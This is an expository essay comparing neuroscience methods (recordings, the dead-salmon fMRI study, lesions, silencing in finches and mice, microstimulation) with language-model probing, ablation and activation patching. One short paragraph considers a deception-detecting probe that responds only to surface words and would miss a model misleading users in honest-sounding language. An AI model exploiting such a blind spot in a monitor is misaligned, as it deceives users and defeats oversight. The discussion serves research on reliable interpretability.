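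The researchers inserted 699 electrode probes covering 279 brain areas. They recorded 621,733 units, of which 75,708 were clearly single neurons. Their main analysis covers the 201 areas with enough of these neurons.

Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, and responses to the reward were also widespread. Information about the picture appeared in fewer areas, first briefly in the classical visual areas and then in a group of midbrain and hindbrain areas, where activity built up gradually and also reflected the mouse's choice.

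This undermines many claims that one area holds one variable. In the past, researchers usually chose a few areas to study based on earlier findings and anatomy. A team that found movement signals in its chosen area might have concluded that this was the area for movement, when it would have found such signals in nearly any other area too. Meshulam and colleagues note that experimenters have sometimes silenced supposedly important areas without much effect on behaviour. However, many areas may only receive signals about a decision that other areas have made, so the map doesn't show that the whole brain decides which way to turn the wheel. Claims about vision are also weakened less than claims about movement, because fewer areas carried information about the picture.

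Decoding is also hard to interpret when two variables usually occur together. The mice made the correct choice on about 81% of trials. A classifier could therefore identify the side of the picture on about 81% of trials using activity from an area that carried only the choice. To find a separate signal for the picture, a researcher has to compare trials when the mouse made the same choice but the picture was on different sides.

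### Information that a language model does not need

Probes of language models raise the same doubt, and researchers can test it by training a network on data where the information doesn't help with the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of ordinary examples.

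They then trained probes on each network to identify the tense of new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network had past-tense training and 82.9% when it had ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to a little over 60%, but it was still almost the same whether or not the training data had contained more than one tense.

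In a simpler experiment, a network classified pairs of letter strings by whether they began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks retain it.

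Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. A network cannot use information it does not contain, so a probe's failure to find information is good evidence that the network does not use it, provided the probe is capable of finding it.

### Removing what the probe found

These were older kinds of network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a transformer, and asked how well it predicts words after losing the information that a probe reads. A linear probe reads a property along some direction w. The following step removes the part of the activations h that lies along that direction:

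h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), then removing the component along w gives h′ = (0, 1). The probe's output is then zero for every text. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the researchers repeated the removal until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

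BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
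| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could decode where phrases start and end, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage caused by removing each one.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy nearly as much. The result for the 12 parts of speech is clearer, because removing information about them lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random dimensions lowered it by about four.

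The evidence that BERT doesn't use information about phrase boundaries is also limited. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict, but in training it mostly predicts hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, accuracy was 57.7%. It fell to 56.2% when they removed the information about phrase ends and to 57.3% when they removed random directions instead, so the information now seemed to matter slightly. They also removed it only just before the final prediction, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have processed it.

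### The dead salmon

In all of these cases the information was there, but researchers can also find signals where none exist. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge which emotion each person was feeling.

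For each voxel, the researchers compared the signal while the photographs were shown with the signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 1,000 tries (p < 0.001), and ignored very small clusters. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity passed this test, as did a smaller one in its spinal column.

The explanation is the number of tests. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, of which about 60,000 represent a human brain. If nothing is happening in any of those 60,000, the expected number that pass is

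60,000 × 0.001 = 60

If the voxels were independent, the chance that none passes would be 0.999^60,000, or about 1 in 10^26. Ignoring small clusters removes only some of the false positives, because neighbouring voxels tend to share noise.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each of the 60,000 voxels would have to reach p < 0.05 / 60,000, or about 0.0000008. This is usually too strict for brain scans because tests on neighbouring voxels are not independent, so statisticians have developed methods that account for this. Another approach limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels a study reports. With a limit of 5%, a map of 1,000 active voxels should contain at most about 50 false ones.

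Bennett and colleagues tried both approaches, and the salmon's activity disappeared, even when they relaxed the limits from 5% to 25%. All the major fMRI programs offered such corrections, but 67 of the 260 relevant studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 reported uncorrected results.

### Choosing and measuring with the same data

Correcting for many tests does not prevent circular selection, in which researchers use the same data to choose voxels and to measure the effect in them. Suppose a team scans 16 people and looks for voxels whose activity correlates with anxiety scores. Among 10,000 voxels of pure noise, about ten will pass p < 0.001. With 16 people, a voxel passes only if its correlation is at least 0.74 in either direction. If the team then reports the strength of the correlation in those voxels, it will be at least 0.74, although the true correlation is zero.

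A correction would remove most or all of these ten voxels. But a voxel with a true correlation of 0.3 can pass only when noise pushes its measured correlation above the threshold, so the effect is real but the published correlation is far too large. The team can avoid this by choosing the voxels with half of the data and measuring their correlation in the other half. A researcher who picks the ten neurons in a language model that best track a concept also needs new text to measure how well they track it.

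In a 2009 article originally titled "Voodoo correlations in social neuroscience", Edward Vul and colleagues analysed 53 papers and criticized 28 of them for this kind of error, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*. A team led by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte found some form of it in 42% of the fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008.

Science News also describes a check by Bradley Schlaggar and colleagues, who had found 13 brain regions in which men and women differed during a language task. When they divided the same people into random groups that mixed men and women, they found "significant" differences in 14 regions.

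*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) cites a 2020 study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in which competent research groups investigated the same question using the same data and got different results.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The nearest equivalent of a dead salmon among language models is a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues gave a random BERT 300 texts from film reviews and averaged its activations over each text. They tested whether many combinations of activations in different layers correlated with the review being positive or negative, and deliberately did not correct for the number of tests. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

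The correlations repeat the salmon's error, and Méloux and colleagues say that a correction would remove them. To judge a probe, they propose running the same analysis on many random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. If 7 out of 100 score at least as high, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, and the trained network's result does not pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to pass it, because the lowest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

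They applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they did better than guessing.

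The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the figure was still about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. The model had therefore learned something about geography in its later layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

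Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the activations of versions of each model with random weights. Another language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge which of the tokens marked in a text had activated the feature.

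In the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the random versions as for the trained one. In the smallest, they scored lower for the random versions. When the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. High scores in the large model thus depended more on each word having a consistent vector than on trained weights.

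### What a random network preserves

Consistent input also explains why a probe can decode sentiment from a BERT with random weights. The network assigns each token a random vector, but uses the same vector whenever the token occurs. Two random vectors of 768 numbers are almost at right angles (their cosine is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04), so "awful" and "wonderful" are easy to tell apart. If the later random layers preserve enough of these differences, the probe can learn which words are common in bad reviews, much as it could from a list of the words in each review.

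The random BERT differs from the salmon because it contains information about the reviews, so a probe should also work on new ones. The salmon's scan contained no information about the photographs, and a second scan would probably have produced different active voxels or none. Sentiment can be read from the random network, but this is not evidence that training teaches a network anything about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues accept this point and argue that researchers should measure how much the trained network adds beyond a random one. Heap and colleagues likewise allow that an autoencoder may faithfully describe the simple processing in a random network.

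A high score from a random network therefore need not mean that the method has failed, but it does mean that the score cannot identify what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found a measure that was more useful for this purpose, the entropy of a feature:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token i. A feature active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way, so their features mostly detected one or a few tokens.

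The sentiment result also does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Individual words reveal the sentiment of many reviews, so a probe can do well on this task even with a random network. A better test would use a property that a probe cannot determine from individual words, as Méloux and colleagues suggest for future work. For example, "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words but have opposite meanings.

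A developer might want to use a probe to detect deception. If the probe does no better on the trained model than on one with random weights, it is probably responding to the words of the text. It would then miss a model that misleads users with the same words an honest model would use.

### A control that no brain allows

More data does not solve these problems. If a researcher tests all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL for a concept unrelated to all of them, about 307 will pass p < 0.001, whether the test uses a thousand texts or a billion. The chance correlations do get weaker with more text, so checking their size as well as their significance helps. But more text also makes it easier to detect real structure that the network merely preserves from its input.

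No one can give a living mouse random connections, leave the rest of its anatomy unchanged and show it the same pictures. Neuroscientists can shuffle their labels, as Schlaggar and colleagues did with men and women, but this removes any link between the activity and the stimulus, including links that an untrained brain would preserve. They can also scan a dead fish, but a dead brain does not process the stimulus at all.

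In a language model, a researcher can do the equivalent without retraining. Randomizing all the weights shows how much of a result depends on training. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing only the later layers shows what those layers add. If developers saved copies of the model during training, the researcher can also run the same probe on each copy to find out when the information appeared.

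## Removing parts: lesions and ablation

In a lesion study, researchers remove part of a system and look for what it can no longer do. Elazar and colleagues instead removed information from BERT wherever a probe could find it.

### Single and double dissociation

A lesion that impairs one ability and spares another produces a dissociation. A patient known as KT could read every regular word and every made-up word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". KT might have lost a part of the brain that handles irregular words, or irregular words may just be harder, in which case any damage to a single reading system would affect them first.

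A second patient, WB, had the opposite problem, which makes that explanation less likely. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Together the two patients form a double dissociation. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) that psychologists have taken this to mean that people read by two routes, a store of known words and a set of spelling rules, and that each patient had lost a different one.

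A single system can still produce some opposite patterns. Suppose accuracy on task 1 drops to 50% after mild damage and then stays there, while accuracy on task 2 stays near 100% until the damage is severe and then falls to zero. A mildly damaged patient does better on task 2 and a severely damaged patient does better on task 1, although both tasks draw on the same resource. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. A resource artefact cannot explain cases where each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks, because the patient with more damage should be worse at both.

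Lesion studies of human patients are also imprecise. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, point out that strokes follow the blood vessels, so they damage some regions often and others rarely, and the damage doesn't follow the borders between functional areas. Researchers usually test patients days to years after the injury, when the brain may already have reorganized.

### The assumption that damage is local

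To work out what a missing part did, researchers normally assume that the remaining parts work as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, called this the locality assumption and argued that it is probably false in general. Her three examples were selective loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty disengaging visual attention, and loss of the ability to recognize faces consciously.

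A patient with brain damage could lose the ability to describe animals but not tools even if the brain has no separate store of knowledge about living things. Suppose that the brain stores knowledge of appearance and knowledge of use separately, and that people know animals mainly by their appearance and tools mainly by their use. Damage to the visual store would then affect animals most. If the stores also support each other, the patient might even forget that cows give milk, which is not a visual fact, because the undamaged store would no longer get enough support to retrieve it. A researcher who assumed locality, meaning that undamaged parts keep working normally, would wrongly conclude that the damage had reached both stores.

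Farah still thought that researchers could learn from brain damage if they treated processing as graded, distributed and interactive. In all three of her cases, she found that dropping the locality assumption gave a more plausible account of the normal mind. Plaut (1994) instead faulted the strong modularity hypothesis, in *Parallel Distributed-Processing Challenges the Strong Modularity Hypothesis, Not the Locality Assumption*.

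Damage can be local in two senses, which are easy to separate in a language model. Ablating one neuron is local in the sense that all the others keep their weights, so they would still respond to any given input exactly as before. But its effects may not be local, because neurons in later layers now receive different inputs, and their activations on the same text can change a great deal.

### A double dissociation without modules

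*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) analysed a small network that Plaut and Tim Shallice had trained to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. According to Bullinaria, it had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten hidden units in between. Additional "clean-up" units corrected activity that was close to a known meaning or pronunciation.

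Cutting connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Two patients show a similar contrast. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones.

Concrete words have more features of meaning in this model, so they depend more on the clean-up units, while abstract words depend more on the direct connections. No part of the network is reserved for either kind of word, but a psychologist who saw only the two damaged networks might have inferred separate stores for concrete and abstract words.

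Bullinaria accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is largely about terminology, because the two lesions were in different places that contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He and Nick Chater had studied networks in which all items share the same hidden units. Small networks often produced double dissociations, because single units did so much of the processing that they acted like modules. In larger networks these disappeared, leaving only a single dissociation in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria advises using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Even then, he found that general damage to one distributed network could produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

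Chance can also produce double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that 1,000 patients have damage to one shared system, and that the difference between their scores on two tasks averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 of them will score more than 20 points higher on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. If journals publish only these striking cases, readers will see a double dissociation. Plaut raised a similar concern about single-case studies, because lesions of equal size in his network varied in their effects.

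Chater concludes that a double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for finding modules. He adds that even a single dissociation is useful if it rules out a whole class of models. For example, some networks that learn to read have trouble reproducing the pattern seen in WB, who read words well but failed on made-up ones.

### Silencing a songbird's brain

Farah's argument concerned permanent damage. Neuroscientists can now also silence a region for minutes or hours, before the brain has time to reorganize. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed that this temporary silencing can be more misleading than a permanent lesion.

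Researchers studied a region of the zebra finch brain called Nif, which sends excitatory signals to another region, HVC. HVC is essential for song and probably generates its timing. In five birds, they injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into Nif on both sides of the brain. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had become variable and unstructured, like the babbling of young birds or the song of adults without HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, and closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC did not explain the change.

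Birds can recover their song without Nif, although from this experiment alone Nif seems necessary for producing it. The researchers permanently destroyed Nif on both sides in five other birds, which began singing again two days later, with songs much the same as before the operation. The birds had not sung in the meantime, so they could not have relearned the song by practising.

To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side. They analysed the four birds in which the lesion had removed more than 80% of Nif. Spontaneous activity in HVC collapsed at once and recovered over several hours. The birds resumed singing after a little more than an hour on average, and some of their early songs were badly degraded. Their songs were back to normal by the second day. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from its pattern before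 the lesion by no more than the normal drift in such recordings.

The researchers also simulated HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each setting off the next, with extra excitation from Nif. When they removed this excitation, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, and activity often stopped before the end of the chain. Letting each neuron adjust, for example by lowering its threshold, restored the activity. HVC could therefore still contain the song after a sudden loss of input but be unable to produce it until its neurons adjust.

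Experiments in rats showed the same contradiction. Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill in five rats, but rats with much larger permanent lesions of the motor cortex could still perform it when tested five to ten days later. In one rat that underwent both procedures, even the lowest dose of the drug disrupted its movements, but it performed normally ten days after the lesion.

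An immediate loss therefore shows that the rest of the system was relying on a region's activity at that moment, but not necessarily that the region performs the lost function. Recovery after a lesion is also ambiguous, because another region may have taken over the lost region's work. In the finches, the lack of practice and the return of HVC's old activity pattern make a takeover unlikely, but researchers rarely have such evidence. The size and duration of a disturbance also matter. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* describes an experiment on four birds in which 200-millisecond flashes of light, aimed at Nif's connections in HVC, left the song intact.

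### Motor planning with two hemispheres

A region can perform a function even if silencing it causes no lasting loss. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016), mice had to plan a movement and hold the plan during a delay. Neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres showed activity that predicted the coming movement. When the researchers briefly silenced the premotor cortex in one hemisphere, this activity disappeared there but soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover.

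Silencing both sides shows that the premotor cortex matters, and that information from one hemisphere can restore the other. A researcher who had silenced only one side at a time might have concluded that the plan was stored somewhere else. Li and colleagues also cut the fibres joining the hemispheres and found that each could maintain its activity alone. The two sides are therefore separate copies that can correct each other.

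Bell and Bultitude describe a similar case in the control of eye movements, where losing either of two areas causes temporary deficits and losing both causes lasting ones.

### Two redundant neurons

The same logic applies to two neurons in a language model. Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1 on French text, and an output unit adds their activations and signals "French" if the total exceeds 0.5.

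| | A | B | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 2 | French |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | French |
| B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 | French |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested one neuron at a time would score both at zero, even though removing both stops the output. If the threshold were 1.5, removing either one would stop the output, and the same researcher would give each neuron full credit. The separate scores don't add up to the joint effect in either case.

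B could also be a backup that is inactive until A fails. Let x be 1 on French text and 0 otherwise, and let A copy x. B is in a later layer, and its activation is x − a, where a is A's activation, or zero if that difference is negative. On French text, A is 1 and B is 0. If the researcher removes A, B's activation rises to 1, which preserves the output. The four outputs are the same as in the table, but recordings from the intact network would never link B to French.

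In a model, the researcher can show A's contribution by removing A while holding B at its normal value of 0. The total is then 0, so the output disappears. Li and colleagues did something similar when they silenced the second hemisphere, but they could not hold it at exactly the activity it would have had otherwise.

### Self-repair in language models

Real language models compensate in this way. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named this the "hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that when McGrath and colleagues ablated components that had seemed causally important, the model's behaviour did not change because other pathways were enough to produce it. Hu and colleagues report that when Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, later components made up for part of the loss,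 by an amount that varied between inputs.

Some compensation happens without a backup component, because the model divides the residual stream by its length, the same step that entropy neurons act through. Suppose the stream is x = (4, 3), which has length 5, and a token has weights w = (1, 0). The token's score is 4/5 = 0.8. If one neuron contributed (2.5, 1) to the stream, removing it leaves (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, and the score becomes 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If the length had stayed at 5, the score would have been 0.3. Removing the neuron lowers the score by only 0.2, although the neuron contributed 0.5, because dividing by a smaller length increases the contribution of everything that remains.

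Both kinds of compensation happen without learning. HVC recovered because its neurons changed over hours, whereas a model's weights stay fixed and it compensates entirely while processing the same text. A small effect of ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component is unused.

### Selective neurons that matter little

Redundancy is one reason a neuron's selectivity may not predict its importance. Hu and colleagues cite work on image networks by Morcos and colleagues (2018) and a later study by Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), which found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much the network's performance depended on it.

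The effect of removing a neuron also depends on the sizes of its activation and output weights, so removing a selective neuron can have less effect than removing an unselective one. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 1 on French and 0 on everything else, and adds 0.1 times its activation to the score for a French word. Neuron Q has an activation of 5 on French and 4 on everything else, and adds its full activation to the same score. On French text, removing P lowers the score by only 0.1 and removing Q lowers it by 5, even though P is perfectly selective and would get a clear label.

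Some selective units are important. Hu and colleagues also cite Bau and colleagues (2020), who found units with understandable meanings and changed a network's behaviour by manipulating them.

### Zeroing, averaging and patching

Ablating a neuron also requires a choice that a surgeon doesn't have. Something must take the place of the missing activation, because later layers will still read a number there. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the effect of an intervention on a component z as

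effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output, z₁ is the component's natural value on that input, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value to z₂. The new value can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on a different input. The last option is called activation patching.

These choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Consider two made-up neurons and a model that processes equal amounts of French and English. The steady neuron has an activation of 4 on every text, and later layers produce nonsense unless it is above 3. The switching neuron has an activation of 10 on French and 0 on English, and the model writes French if it is above 3. The researcher intervenes while the model is processing French:

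| New value | Steady neuron | Switching neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0: nonsense | 0: French lost |
| Average | 4: no change | 5: no change |
| Patched from an English text | 4: no change | 0: French lost |
| Patched from another French text | 4: no change | 10: no change |

Zeroing makes the steady neuron look essential for French, although it carries no information about the language. Averaging makes the switching neuron look irrelevant because 5 is on the same side of the threshold as 10, even though the neuron never takes that value in normal use. Patching tests whether the difference between two texts matters, so the result depends on the choice of the second text.

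Different ablation methods can give different results for the same neuron without any of them being wrong, because they test different things. Setting the neuron's activity to zero tests whether the model depends on that activity at all, including any constant part. Replacing the activity with its average keeps the typical level, so it tests only whether the model depends on the variation from text to text. If a paper reports only that a neuron was "ablated", readers can't tell which test was run.

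Nif resembles the steady neuron because HVC depended on its excitation, and the drug cut that excitation off abruptly, much as zeroing does. The simulated HVC recovered once its neurons had adjusted to the missing input. A language model's neurons cannot adjust their thresholds, but a researcher can keep their input at its usual level by replacing a neuron's activation with its average instead of zero.

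Hu and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda (2024) for the finding that the results of patching vary with both the replacement and the measure m. Suppose an intervention lowers the correct word's score by 2 relative to its only rival. If the model originally gave the correct word a probability of 50%, that falls to about 12%, but a probability of 99.9% falls only to about 99.3%. A researcher who measures probability would therefore see a large effect in the first case and almost none in the second, even though the score changed by the same amount.

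### Necessary for a task, but not specific to it

In some language models, removing one particular weight out of billions ruins the whole model. A researcher who removed that weight and tested the model only on French would see it fail, and might call the weight "the French weight". But the model would also fail at German and arithmetic, so the weight is necessary for French in the same sense that a power cable is. A researcher could make the same mistake about a transistor in a microprocessor.

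Testing other tasks can show whether a lesion's effect is specific. If removing a weight eliminates a model's French but spares its German and arithmetic, the weight has some special connection with French. But this is only a single dissociation, and French may simply be the task that the model performed least securely. To test that possibility, the researcher needs a different lesion that impairs German and spares French, or a comparison with random lesions that cause the same amount of general damage.

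### A language network in language models

The most direct transfer of the lesion method to language models began with the localizer, a standard brain-imaging procedure. Neuroscientists find a person's language network by comparing brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this procedure to 18 language models, using 240 12-word sentences and 240 strings of 12 made-up words from the human experiments.

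Their units were the numbers in the residual stream after each transformer block, rather than feed-forward neurons. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 blocks with 4,096 such numbers each, or 131,072 units. They ranked the units by how reliably their activation was higher for sentences, and called the highest-ranking ones the model's language network. The top 1% of this Llama model is about 1,300 units.

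They then ablated these units in ten of the models. For comparison, they ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the rest, three times for each model. In one demonstration, all five models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" before ablation. They still did so, or came close, after losing a random 1% of their units, but produced gibberish, such as "fool" repeated over and over, after losing the top 1% of language units.

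The researchers also used three sets of language tests, which covered grammar and general understanding. Removing only the top 0.125% of language units, about 160 in a Llama model, clearly lowered scores, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Scores fell much more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on two tests of inference.

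The units also responded somewhat like the human language network. Their activation was highest for sentences and lower for scrambled words, sentences with made-up content words, and scrambled made-up words. They responded less to equations and computer code than to language. In two sets of brain scans, the language units predicted people's brain activity better than random units, but only when the researchers used very few units. With 0.5% or 1% of a model's units, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

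AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two other localizers on ten models trained to follow instructions. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. They expected removing these units to hurt performance more on difficult mathematics problems than on easy ones, and saw this pattern clearly in three models. To find units for social reasoning, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph or map. Removing those units had the expected effect on questions about false beliefs in four models.

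The results may be mixed because the models organize these abilities differently, or because the localizers failed to find the right units. Ranking always produces a top 1%, whether or not a network exists, and ten stories of each kind are very few for choosing 1,300 units out of 131,072. AlKhamissi and colleagues also note that they used one benchmark for each ability and tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

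The language result is much stronger, since it held in all ten models and removing random units did little harm. Removing units chosen for their selectivity did severe damage, even though other work suggests that a unit's selectivity correlates poorly with its importance. Both findings can be true, because the poor correlation concerns individual units, whereas here the researchers removed hundreds or thousands together, which would overcome most redundancy.

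The interpretation of an ablation depends on the type of unit removed. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, overwriting one of its numbers removes contributions from many components. Bell and Bultitude describe the same difficulty in animals, where removing a patch of cortex by suction also tends to cut fibres that pass through it. Toxins that kill only neurons can spare those fibres. Ablating a feed-forward neuron is closer to using the toxin, because it removes that neuron's contribution and leaves those of other components in the stream.

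The random units matched the language units in number, but not necessarily in the size of their activations. If the language units tend to have larger activations, removing them disturbs the stream more, whatever their function. A stricter control would compare the language units with equally active units that do not prefer sentences.

The largest difference from the brain is in which abilities survive the damage. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic, reason and understand what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without its language units cannot perform any task, because it receives every task as text. They have shown that these units are necessary for language and that random units mostly are not. The evidence that the units are specific to language comes from what activates them, not from other abilities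 surviving their removal.

### Removals that a researcher can undo

Researchers keep a model's original weights when they ablate it, so every experiment can start from the same undamaged network. They can remove one set of units, run both tests, restore the units and repeat the process with another set. Differences between individuals therefore can't explain a double dissociation in a model, as they might for KT and WB, who had different injuries and different histories of reading. Researchers can also make thousands of random lesions of the same size and check whether an apparent dissociation falls in the tail of the distribution of results.

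Models also compensate for a lesion only within the same computation, unless someone trains them further afterwards. A researcher can therefore record every later component with and without the ablated one, find those whose activations changed, and hold them at their original values to measure how much they compensated. In a brain, regrowth, practice and adjustments like those in HVC all act at once over hours or years. Because both lesions and sudden silencing can mislead, *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* proposes varying the timing of a temporary inactivation in three stages to separate a region's own contribution from its indirect effects.

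A researcher can also remove any combination of neurons. This is the only sure way to find redundant neurons like A and B, although there are soon too many combinations to test them all. Li and colleagues had an obvious pair to silence because the brain has two hemispheres, but nothing in a language model's architecture indicates which neurons are copies of each other.

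## Driving and editing parts: stimulation, steering and knowledge edits

A researcher can also activate a part instead of removing it, and see what the system does. This helps to show whether the brain uses a signal that recording or decoding has found. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond consistently to depth cues in specially made images, although people see no coherent depth in them.

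### Changing a monkey's judgment with a current

In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated the middle temporal area (MT) of monkeys, where more than 90% of neurons are selective for the direction of movement. Neurons that prefer the same direction lie together in columns, so a small current can activate many cells with similar preferences. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the experiment and the work that led to it.

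A monkey watched a patch of dots for one or two seconds, then looked towards one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions the dots had moved in. A chosen percentage of the dots moved together while the rest jumped about at random. The task became harder as this percentage fell.

The team had already recorded from 60 MT neurons during the task and calculated how well an observer could do the task using only one neuron and its opposite. For 76% of the neurons, this observer would need between half and twice as many correlated dots as the monkey did. They had also injected a toxin into MT, which raised the percentage of correlated dots a monkey needed by a factor of three to eight. But the recordings did not show that the monkey used these signals, and the toxin could have had this effect even if MT only supplied steady excitation to another area, much as Nif does for HVC in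 the zebra finch.

Salzman and colleagues placed an electrode among cells with the same preferred direction and applied 10-microampere pulses, 200 a second, on a random half of the trials. They tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkey's choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of these the monkey chose the cells' preferred direction more often. If the current had only confused the monkeys, each shift would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of at least 29 out of 30 in the preferred direction would have been about 1 in 35 million.

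The researchers expressed each shift as the percentage of correlated dots that would have had the same effect. In two of the experiments, the shifts were 7.7% and 20.1%. With a shift of 7.7%, a display with 5% of the dots moving against the preferred direction would get about the same responses as one with 2.7% moving along it.

This result goes beyond recording and lesions because the effect matched what the cells signal. Steady excitation of another area would not push the monkey's choice towards whichever direction the cells at the electrode preferred. The current probably did not act directly on eye movements, since the positions of the two lights varied between experiments and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion.

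It is less certain which cells produced the effect. An earlier study suggested that such a current directly activates cells within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip. In one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions, so the effect must have depended mainly on cells near the tip. But later imaging experiments found that even low currents activate scattered cells, some of them millimetres away, probably because the current excites axons near the electrode.

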